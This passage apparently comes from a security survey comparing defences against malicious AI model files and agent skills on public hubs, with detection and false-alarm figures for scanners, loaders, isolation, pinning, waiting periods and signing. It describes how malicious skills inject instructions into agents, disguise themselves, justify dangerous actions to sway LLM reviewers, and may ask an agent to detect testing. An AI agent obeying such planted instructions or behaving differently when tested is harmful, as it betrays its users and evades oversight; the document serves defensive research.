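| Guo and colleagues | Static | 35.6% | 9.6% |
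| Guo and colleagues | With an LLM | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Static, only serious alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Differences in test setup explain some of the range in detection rates. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, whereas Wang and colleagues ignored alerts below "high" severity. Wang and colleagues also gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, so the scanners did not check any harmful scripts.

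Results depend at least as much on which malicious skills are tested. Guo and colleagues collected 703 real ones and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Most told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the real skills but only 21.6% of the full benchmark, which also includes 3,214 generated skills covering many kinds of attack. The higher rate reflects a few recent campaigns, while the lower one gives an idea of how well VirusTotal might work if attackers changed their methods. VirusTotal raised only four false alarms, but this probably understates how often it flags harmless skills, because those in the test had all passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal.

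The 98.6% in the first row is harder to explain. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Cisco's static mode reached at most about 23% on 703 real skills, from which Ji and colleagues drew their 622. The same scanner reached 98.2% with an LLM. Ji and colleagues call their version static, but they also report that it used about 5,600 tokens per skill. A purely static scan uses none, so the LLM was probably switched on. If so, the scanner fell to 10% even with an LLM reviewer, which is more worrying.

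LLM review did better in a retest. In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the same two kinds of disguise to small sets of malicious skills. Cisco's static mode caught none of them. Its LLM mode caught 75.6% with the lighter disguise and 98.0% with the heavier one, but it also flagged 19.6% of harmless skills. Results may depend on which model does the reviewing and whether the attacker could practise on that particular scanner.

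False-positive rates also vary widely with the source of the harmless skills. SkillFortify, a static scanner, raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills in its developer's own test, described in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026). The developer had constructed these skills and warned that real ones would be a harder test. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, SkillFortify flagged 49.9% of harmless skills and caught 25.3% of malicious ones. Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, and its false-positive rate rose from 9.4% on skills from familiar collections to 62.4% on skills from unfamiliar ones.

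Scanners also disagree about skills on hubs, which is unsurprising given such unstable scores. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh and found only 33 that all five flagged. On ClawHub, Koc and colleagues found that pairs of scanners agreed only slightly more often than by chance.

### What an LLM reviewer adds

In a test by Guo and colleagues, adding an LLM to Cisco's scanner raised its detection rate from 35.6% to 92.7%. They attribute the gain to the LLM's ability to read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether the advertised task justifies what the skill asks for, which static rules cannot do. The best scanner in the test, a Sentry product that also uses an LLM, caught 98.4%.

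The same ability produces false alarms, because many harmless skills install helper programs, run commands and request access tokens. The LLM raised Cisco's false alarms from 384 to 1,465 among the 4,000 harmless skills. At that rate, scanning the 67,453 skills in OpenClaw's published data would produce more than 24,000 false alarms.

LLM reviewers are less effective when a skill's harm comes entirely from its written instructions. Tencent's scanner caught 99.2% of skills with harmful code, but only 74.8% of those that relied on written instructions alone. It caught only 35.8% of skills whose instructions made the agent give biased or false answers, such as the one that misreported malaria figures. These attacks are hard to pick out because ordinary skills also include instructions on how the agent should answer.

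Even these figures may be too high. GPT-5.4-mini, the model behind Tencent's and Cisco's LLM reviews in this test, also helped decide which generated attacks had worked and could enter the benchmark. It most influenced the selection of prose attacks, which leave few other traces. If the model had trouble recognising some kind of manipulation, the benchmark may contain too few examples of it.

A stronger model can reduce false alarms. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) ran one scanner with different models on 5,520 skills and found that the false-positive rate varied most between models. The best models had F1 scores above 0.98 under a lenient scoring rule, but the same group made the scanner and the benchmark. Adding a weak model can make a scanner less accurate. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a model with 8 billion parameters to Cisco's scanner, the scanner caught five fewer malicious skills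 and flagged seven more harmless ones.

### Skills that explain themselves

An LLM reviewer needs information about a skill's purpose to assess whether its actions are justified, and that information comes mainly from the skill's author. Trail of Bits exploited this in its fourth skill by including a plausible business reason for a dangerous change. Cisco's LLM reviewer detected the change, rated it low risk and passed the skill. The skill contained nothing an agent could use to check whether the claimed circumstances were real.

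Trail of Bits then looked at Anthropic's official skills for handling Office documents. They include a script that makes another program load extra code, apparently to get around a restriction in some isolated environments. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. The LLM reviewer rated this low risk too, again apparently because of the explanation in the skill. This rating was correct, although the reviewer had misjudged the test skill for much the same reason. A reviewer that ignored explanations might have caught the attack, but it would probably have flagged Anthropic's skill as well.

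Sometimes a skill's own files contradict the explanation given for its behavior. Li and colleagues describe a skill that was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. Its script had no confirmation step, but an LLM reviewer accepted the description and passed the skill. When Li and colleagues ran it without confirming anything, it deleted the files.

Experiments on ordinary software suggest that context sways LLMs even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check identical code for security flaws and changed only the accompanying information. Changing the wording of the task had an average effect of 33.2% on the team's measure, compared with 23.5% for an earlier tool's verdict and 18.4% for the code author's reputation. The changes mostly affected how readily the models flagged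 code as unsafe and did not make them better at telling safe code from unsafe code.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes the same study but notes 28 cases in which a comment caused a miss. A reassuring comment may therefore do little on average, but an attacker who can keep submitting new versions to a hub needs only one that works.

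Telling the model to be suspicious seems a weak defence. According to *Trusting the Tool*, one experiment had more success by separating the code from comments that the model could not verify. A hub could similarly ask an LLM what a skill's scripts do, without showing it the author's explanations, and then compare its answer with the description. This would have a good chance of catching the missing confirmation step. It would not help much with a skill whose harm is in the instructions, because the scanner has to review that text.

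### Running the skill with an agent

Disguise changes how a skill looks, but a skill that steals a password still has to read the password and send it somewhere. Ji and colleagues built a dynamic scanner, SkillDetonate, that looks for these effects:

1. SkillDetonate starts an ordinary AI agent in an isolated environment and has it use the skill.
2. If the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as a private key, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the contents. The real secret is never exposed.
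3. SkillDetonate follows the marker. If it turns up in something the agent writes, the information must have come from that file. If a program reads marked data, SkillDetonate treats everything the program writes afterwards as marked, so encrypting the data does not hide where it came from.
4. If the skill produces new written instructions while it is running, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent to follow as well.
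5. SkillDetonate reports the skill if marked data goes to an address that is not on an allowlist. It also reports skills that write outside permitted folders or install programs from untrusted sources.

The verdict depends on the recorded events, not on the agent's opinion of the skill. The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill that reads a private file and uses the internet appeared to be stealing data. The fourth step deals with skills that hide their harmful instructions until they run. When Ji and colleagues turned it off, detection of the heavily disguised skills fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

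### What SkillDetonate caught

The team compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with an LLM agent that they simply asked whether each skill was malicious.

| Skills tested | SkillDetonate | Cisco | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks, original | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| Benchmark attacks, lighter disguise | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Benchmark attacks, heavier disguise | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78.7% |
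| Benchmark attacks, another team's disguise | 89.3% | 84.7% | 38.0% |
| Real attacks, original | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Real attacks, lighter disguise | 83.8% | 10.1% | 79.4% |
| Real attacks, heavier disguise | 90.5% | 9.6% | 56.6% |
| Harmless benchmark skills flagged, average | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Seconds per skill | 153 | 21 | 38 |

For the benchmark attacks, Ji and colleagues report an average of 97% across the first three rows, or 94.8% with the fourth included. The average for real attacks is 87.3%.

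SkillDetonate's scores hardly change with the disguise, which is the main point in its favour. But the team designed both disguises to fool scanners that read skills, and SkillDetonate runs them, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Cisco's scanner did better on the 622 real, undisguised skills, missing about 9 while SkillDetonate missed about 77, so it would make sense for a hub to use both.

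The 87.3% detection rate probably overstates how well SkillDetonate would do on a hub. Ji and colleagues left out 81 of the 703 real skills because they could not reproduce the harm in a single Linux environment. They consider their estimate conservative, but a hub would still have to deal with skills like these. If all 81 count as misses, SkillDetonate caught 77.5% of the original versions.

The 2% false-positive rate comes from three false alarms in 150 tests of only 50 skills, each in three versions. All 50 came from the benchmark, so the rate on real harmless skills is unknown. At 2%, scanning OpenClaw's 67,453 skills would produce about 1,350 false alarms, which a hub could review by hand.

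Speed is not much of an obstacle. At 153 seconds per skill, one machine could check those 67,453 skills in around four months, and ten machines could do it in under two weeks.

### Harmful steps the agent never took

Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a harmful instruction that the agent read but did not carry out, so the test produced no harmful behavior to detect. Other skills needed a live server, an account or an access key that the test did not provide, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

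Test runs have long been able to miss malicious behavior that isn't triggered during the test, and here the trigger is the agent's own decision. An agent that refuses a harmful instruction protects its own user, but its refusal is little evidence that the skill is safe for users of other models, who may have a less cautious agent or have given it more freedom.

As with other missed triggers, repeating the test doesn't help if the model always refuses, though a different model might obey. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction inside the isolated environment. They also warn that a skill could ask the agent to work out whether it is being tested, which would bring back the problem Google had with Bouncer.

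*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a scanner that counts a skill as malicious if the scanner's record shows that the skill led the agent to a harmful step, even if the agent refused to take it. The scanner also prepares files and tasks that are likely to bring out hidden behaviour, and imitates outside services that the test cannot use. It caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones. An LLM reviewer that only read the skills caught 49 malicious skills but flagged 45 harmless ones.

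Counting refused steps would probably have caught many of the malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed. But a refused step has no effects to measure, so a person or program would have to judge from the text whether it would have been harmful, and a persuasive explanation could again sway that judgment.

Lan and Xiao also rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds to make them harder to detect. Static scanners mostly failed after one or two rounds, while the new dynamic scanner still caught 19 or 20 in every round. But Lan and Xiao used the static scanners' scores to choose which versions to keep for the next round, so an attacker who optimised against the dynamic scanner might have evaded it more often.

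### Setting up the right conditions

SkillSentry, a scanner by Li and colleagues, first analyzes what a skill might do, then adds a decoy to trigger that behavior, such as a file of the kind the skill might steal. It runs the same task with and without the skill, and with and without the decoy. It treats an action as evidence against the skill only if the action was completed, happened only with the skill enabled, and was not needed for the advertised task.

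Without first reading the skill for guidance, test runs caught only 8% of malicious skills on one benchmark and 4% on another. The full method, which reads the skill first, caught 96.1% and 94.7%, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 2.3%. It took about two minutes per skill on one sample, but it used roughly 188,000 input tokens per skill, compared with 14,100 for SkillDetonate.

SkillSentry labels a skill "unresolved" if it cannot trigger the behaviour it is testing, much as ClawHub marks an audit as an error if it cannot complete it.

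Truong-Le and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much each kind of evidence helps by giving the same LLM system different information about 140 skills.

| Evidence given to the LLM system | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and test-run evidence | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

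Evidence from test runs was the most useful addition because it both improved detection and reduced false alarms. Static findings alone made the system flag too few skills, but they helped when combined with test-run evidence. In this study too, a step the agent refused could count against a skill if the system could trace that step to the skill's own files.

The system still made some odd decisions, such as classifying a harmless research tool as malware, with a score of 92 out of 100, when its own report described the installation command as benign and the evidence from the test run as below the threshold for concern. DITTO's LLM reviewer similarly contradicted itself on pickle files. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once, so another run might have given different results, and they did not test skills designed to evade their system. About two-thirds of the skills counted as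 harmless in the wider collection came from a public list that the team had not checked for malware, so a few of the apparent false alarms could be correct.

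## Tests of defences that limit what an upload can do

A scanner can stop only the malicious uploads it recognises, and it often misses them when attackers adapt. Other defences limit what any upload can do, so they can work against attacks that nobody has recognised. However, a limit strict enough to stop an attack may also stop a harmless model or skill from working. A good test therefore measures both how many attacks a defence stops and how many legitimate uses it breaks.

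### Restricted loaders

The restricted loader most people encounter is PyTorch's weights-only loader, which has been on by default since version 2.6. It permits only a short list of functions that PyTorch needs to rebuild ordinary models. If a pickle file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error, whether or not the file is malicious.

The list suits plain PyTorch models, but many libraries save their own objects. *PickleBall* reports that of 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that needed something the loader blocks. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

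Users can add names to the list, but they have to work out which ones are safe. Some library developers switch the loader off instead. The text-processing library flair does this because its models would otherwise fail to load. Someone who follows the instructions for a popular flair model therefore loses the protection, perhaps without knowing it, and has to rely on scanners. Hugging Face's pickle scanner marked some of that model's imports as suspicious, and the PickleBall team had to read the library's source code to confirm that the model was harmless.

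The team's own loader, PickleBall, works out a separate list for each library:

1. It takes the library's source code and the class of model that the user expects to load.
2. If the class names a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits that function and notes the types of data the function needs.
3. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and notes its subclasses and the types of data its objects hold.
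4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every type it has noted, until it finds no new ones.

PickleBall makes the list without reading the model file, so an attacker cannot influence it by changing the file. It also separates what a file may import from what it may call. For the flair library, it permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. If a file imports something that isn't permitted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. This lets a harmless model load even if it contains unneeded training records.

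| Loader | Harmless models loaded, of 252 | Malicious models stopped, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |

The test overstates how often the standard loader would fail in everyday use. All 95 models it refused came from four of the 16 libraries tested. The survey's 15.4% is a better guide to how often users of popular pickle-only repositories will have trouble. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 refused models but failed on two that the standard loader accepted. Of its 51 failures, 36 were recent YOLO models, which refer to their own components by inconsistent names.

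PickleBall increased loading time by an average of 2.6%, and making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library. The 2.6% is relative to a version of pickle written in Python, so people who normally use the faster C version might notice a larger delay. The team also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. Library developers could do this work once and publish the list with each release, which would take much less work overall than having every user do it.

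PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files, but the standard loader did too, so this result doesn't set PickleBall apart. Scans of Hugging Face supplied 82 of the files, and the team built the other two to fool scanners, so the test doesn't show how either loader would handle an attack designed for it. PickleBall's developers acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although they knew of no such attack.

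The standard loader has also had flaws. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* describes one that allowed a model file to run code despite the restriction. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records another that could corrupt memory and might also let a file run code. PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.10.0. Pradhan and colleagues report that a ShadowPickle attack also gets past the loader, and PyTorch does not seem to have announced a fix. A restricted loader is still much safer than an unrestricted one, but people who rely on it need to keep PyTorch up to date.

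### Safer formats

A format that stores only data, such as safetensors, needs no list of permitted functions. Switching to safetensors takes most publishers very little work, because Hugging Face offers a tool that converts PyTorch files automatically. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), this tool accounted for 95.7% of adoptions, but 98.7% of the repositories that used it also kept their old PyTorch files.

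A repository with both pickle and safetensors files protects only users whose software loads the safetensors file. In the PickleBall survey, such repositories had 1.7 billion downloads a month by March 2025, and repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million. Download counts don't show which file people loaded.

The same survey found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. DITTO later found it in 9.3% of repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures don't show how much pickle use changed, because PickleBall counted popular repositories of any age, including old models that people still use, while DITTO counted only new ones.

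The two teams also identified pickle differently. The PickleBall team relied on file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues checked files that had no valid scan result and excluded 580 that did not need pickle. Those 580 were only about 6% of the 10,125 suspected files, so the age of the repositories probably explains more of the difference. The lower figure is encouraging for new models, but someone choosing among all popular models will still often encounter pickle.

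Pickle files can also reappear when someone fine-tunes a safe model. The PickleBall paper describes fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Most users don't need that file to run the model, so an organisation could block it with little disruption.

### Rebuilding a clean file

Another approach copies only the parts a model needs into a new file. Düzgün's gguf-radar does this for GGUF files without changing the weights. It cleans four places where data can be hidden, including the chat template and the space after the weights, where the Mir2k trojan was. The model still needs a template to format conversations, so whoever rebuilds the file needs a trustworthy one, ideally from the original publisher.

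Düzgün does not report how many harmless models still work properly after rebuilding. Leaving the weights unchanged should preserve what the model has learned, but it also preserves any malware stored in the weights and any backdoor an attacker trained into them.

In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tested a way of removing malware stored in a model's weights. Each weight in the models they used is a 32-bit number, and 23 of those bits hold its fine detail. An attacker can replace the least important of these bits with pieces of a program. GrayShield overwrites the last 19 bits with an unrelated pattern, which changes a normal weight by no more than about 6%.

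Suppose that P is the hidden program and G is the pattern that replaces it. If G does not depend on P, someone who reads those bits afterwards learns nothing about P. In the notation of information theory,

I(P; G) = 0

where I is the amount of information that one gives about the other. Error-correcting codes can't help the attacker, because no trace of the program is left in those bits to correct.

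The tests covered four language and image models, two real pieces of malware and five ways of encoding the malware. After the overwrite, an attacker recovered about half of the bits correctly, no better than guessing. Model accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Rounding the weights to 8-bit precision also reduced recovery to chance, so some people may already be destroying hidden malware when they compress a model.

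GrayShield's guarantee covers only the bits it overwrites. By default it skips some layers, and a program hidden there would survive. The models tested were small by current standards, and many large language models store weights at lower precision, which leaves fewer spare bits. Malware stored in weights is a less urgent threat than code that runs when a model loads.

Rebuilding also changes the file's hash, so the rebuilt copy will no longer match the publisher's signature or any hash list of approved or malicious files. An organisation that rebuilds models therefore has to keep its own record of which original each copy came from.

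### Isolation and permissions

Isolation is meant to leave harmful code with nothing to steal or damage if it runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends running each skill or tool with a restricted view of the files, no credentials unless someone has granted them, and network access only to allowlisted addresses. The paper also warns that isolation fails if a skill can reach an unrestricted command line, a helper program outside the isolated environment or an unfiltered connection.

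Nobody seems to have measured how often this standard set-up prevents harm from hub uploads. It should stop many simple attacks, since it leaves no passwords for a password stealer to take. But one version of the Qwen2 malware could break out of a container. The AI agent's fake models also sent stolen data to Hugging Face, which a model server's allowlist would probably include.

Isolating a skill's written instructions is harder than isolating its code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, explains that these instructions run inside the agent's context, the text the agent works from. The only defence there is for the agent to ignore bad instructions, and prompt injection often defeats it.

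The best measurements come from tools that restrict what a skill can make an agent do. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires each skill to come with a list of the permissions it needs, much as an Android app does. It checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that the list does not cover. Before the agent runs a script, a second AI agent reads it to work out which permissions it would use.

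The researchers took 50 legitimate skills from SkillInject, a benchmark that also supplies versions of each skill with attacks inserted. They ran these with three coding agents, with and without SkillGuard. Some attacks blended in with the skill's normal instructions, and others were obvious.

| Outcome | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks that succeeded | 35.3% | 20.7% |
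| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini CLI | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, Codex CLI | 97.6% | 78.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, Claude Code | 70.7% | 70.7% |

SkillGuard prevented about half of the attacks that succeeded without it, but 54% of the disguised attacks still worked on Gemini CLI. It also caused some honest users' tasks to fail, all of them on Codex CLI, and increased token use by 24.7% on average.

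SkillGuard could perform worse on a public hub than it did in the tests. The researchers wrote the permission lists from the clean versions of the skills, so an inserted attack often needed a permission that wasn't listed. A malicious publisher would write both the skill and its list, and could request every permission the attack needed. On the other hand, the researchers automatically approved every listed permission, and a careful user might refuse some.

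A permission list also can't allow good uses of a permission while blocking bad ones. The postmark-mcp server needed permission to send email, and it stole email by adding a blind-copy address. Blocking the theft would have required a rule about who could receive the messages.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by checking whether each action is necessary for the user's current request. One real skill for charting the user's working hours also included instructions for the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and collect details of the computer. SkillScope tests a suspicious action by removing it and running the task again. If the task still succeeds, or if the request never authorised the action, it rewrites the skill so that the action is available only for tasks that call for it.

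SkillScope reduced unnecessary actions by 88.56% in a test by Wu and colleagues, and every legitimate task still worked. It also found unnecessary actions in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, or about 10%. This figure is not a count of malware, because many of these skills were probably just written carelessly. Wu and colleagues say SkillScope doesn't cover behaviour that appears in neither the skill's files nor the test runs. For that, they recommend isolation and filtering of outgoing traffic.

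### Pinning an exact version

Pinning means always using one exact version of an upload instead of the publisher's latest release. It keeps changes made inside the package after approval from reaching users. Model files change often. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 32.81% of 52,227 models had changes to their model files, averaging 12 changes each. Most of these changes were presumably honest.

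Users who pinned an early version of the Paperclip copies would have kept a harmless one. Pinning would have helped less with Mir2k, because its first version already contained the trojan.

Pinning a skill does not pin the outside software it uses. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a script relied on an outside package without specifying a version. The package could be harmless or not yet exist when a reviewer checked the skill, and a malicious version could be published later. According to the paper, pinning such packages would prevent this with almost no effort from the skill's author.

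The main drawback of pinning is missing later improvements, including security fixes. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulated how npm would have chosen package versions at various points in the past. Projects that pinned their direct dependencies ended up with more outdated and vulnerable software. Pinning could also increase exposure to malicious updates in projects with many indirect dependencies, because of the way npm chooses versions. This objection is weaker for a model, which usually has few dependencies, than for a skill that installs npm packages. For those skills, it makes sense to pin the indirect dependencies too.

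### Waiting before installing

A waiting period delays each new version for a few days, in the hope that someone else will discover any malware first. Evidence from ordinary software registries is encouraging. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, which found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. The sample includes only attacks that were discovered, so the results may overstate how well waiting works against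 attacks that stay hidden for longer.

Many projects could easily adopt a waiting period, but few did at first. GitHub added the option to Dependabot, its tool for updating packages automatically, in July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had tried it by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common delay. The study did not measure whether waiting prevented any attacks. GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026).

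insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects that waiting delays bug fixes and security patches, and doubts that it is effective. The delay is a real cost, and an urgent patch should be exempt. But the registry data are fairly strong evidence against the second objection, at least for stolen accounts.

Nobody seems to have tested waiting periods on AI hubs, where malicious uploads can stay up much longer. The known cases give a rough idea of how well a seven-day wait would have worked.

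| Case | Time between the harmful version and its discovery or removal | Would seven days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Models published by an AI agent | Less than a day | Yes |
| Mir2k's harmful templates | At most about a day | Yes |
| Fake Qwen2 model with a reverse shell | Three days | Probably |
| postmark-mcp, on npm | Eight days | No, by a day |
| Paperclip copies on skills.sh | 22 days | No |
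| ClawHub connector with an oversized file | At least 45 days | No |

The wait was long enough for the models but not for the agent tools. Six cases are too few to show that the two differ in general, but skill users may need to wait weeks rather than days. Waiting also works only if someone examines the upload in the meantime, which is more likely for a popular npm package than for an obscure skill.

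### Curated collections

Trail of Bits advises organisations not to use public skill marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work. It recommends a curated collection instead, with pinned versions and control over who can add or update a skill. It maintains such a collection but does not measure how much safer it is, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of curated and open skill collections.

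Curation is still worthwhile because it makes careful review practical. An organisation that needs 200 skills could scan them with Cisco's tool and an LLM, which flagged 36.6% of harmless skills in one benchmark. At that rate, the scan would produce about 73 false alarms, few enough for a person to check.

This gives employees less choice and slower access to new tools. If approval takes too long, some may get tools from outside the collection, which would leave them with no protection. The organisation also has to review every update, because software that changes after approval can fool curators as easily as it fooled the app stores.

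### What a signature shows

A digital signature lets users confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. The TrojanPony campaign, for example, used a genuine, validly signed program to load its malware.

Signing is most useful against impersonation. The fake copies of OpenAI's Privacy Filter and Alibaba's Qwen2 could not have carried valid signatures from those companies unless the attacker had stolen their keys. But signatures help only if the real publisher signs its models and the user's software requires a signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still manual.

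The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only the weights, which lets someone else alter the templates and settings. Its attack worked in that situation but would fail if the publisher signed the whole package and the user's software checked it each time. Checking very large models can be slow. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that current methods, which use ordinary processors, are impractical for repeated checks during a model's development and use, and proposes using graphics processors instead.

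The measurements of publisher checks come from ordinary software. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, fewer than half as many as a one-day wait would have blocked. Attackers with the same access could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding the missing evidence.

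The rule also blocked installation of 1.6% of the most popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. One legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. In a wider survey of attacks on npm, the rule flagged none of the 119 malicious versions that came through the projects' own approved publishing systems, because they had the right origin.

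### Which measures answer which evasions

The table shows what each measure can do alone against the four evasion patterns described earlier. None reliably removes a backdoor trained into the weights, though isolation can limit what an agent does once the backdoor is active.

| Measure | Recognising the test environment | Delayed activation | Fetching harmful content later | Post-approval change |
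|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loader | Blocks forbidden pickle code wherever it runs | Blocks forbidden pickle code at every load | Yes, if pickle code does the fetching | Yes, for changes to the pickle |
| Safetensors | Yes, for code that runs on loading | Yes, for code that runs on loading | Yes, if loading would trigger the fetching | Yes, if the user accepts no other format |
| Clean rebuild | Removes hidden data without needing a test | Yes, for templates and hidden data that it removes | Only if the instruction to fetch is in a part it removes | Yes, for users who keep the rebuilt copy |
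| Isolation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Yes, if the network rules block the source | Limits the damage |
| Pinning | No | No | Only for outside packages that are also pinned | Yes, for changes inside the package |
| Waiting period | Only if someone discovers the harm in time | Only if someone discovers the harm in time | Only if someone discovers the harm in time | Yes, if someone discovers the change in time |
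| Curated collection | Only if the reviewers notice | Only if the reviewers notice | Only if the reviewers check or forbid outside content | Yes, if the reviewers approve every update |
| Signing | No | No | No, unless the fetched content also needs a trusted signature | Only if the change came from someone without the publisher's key |
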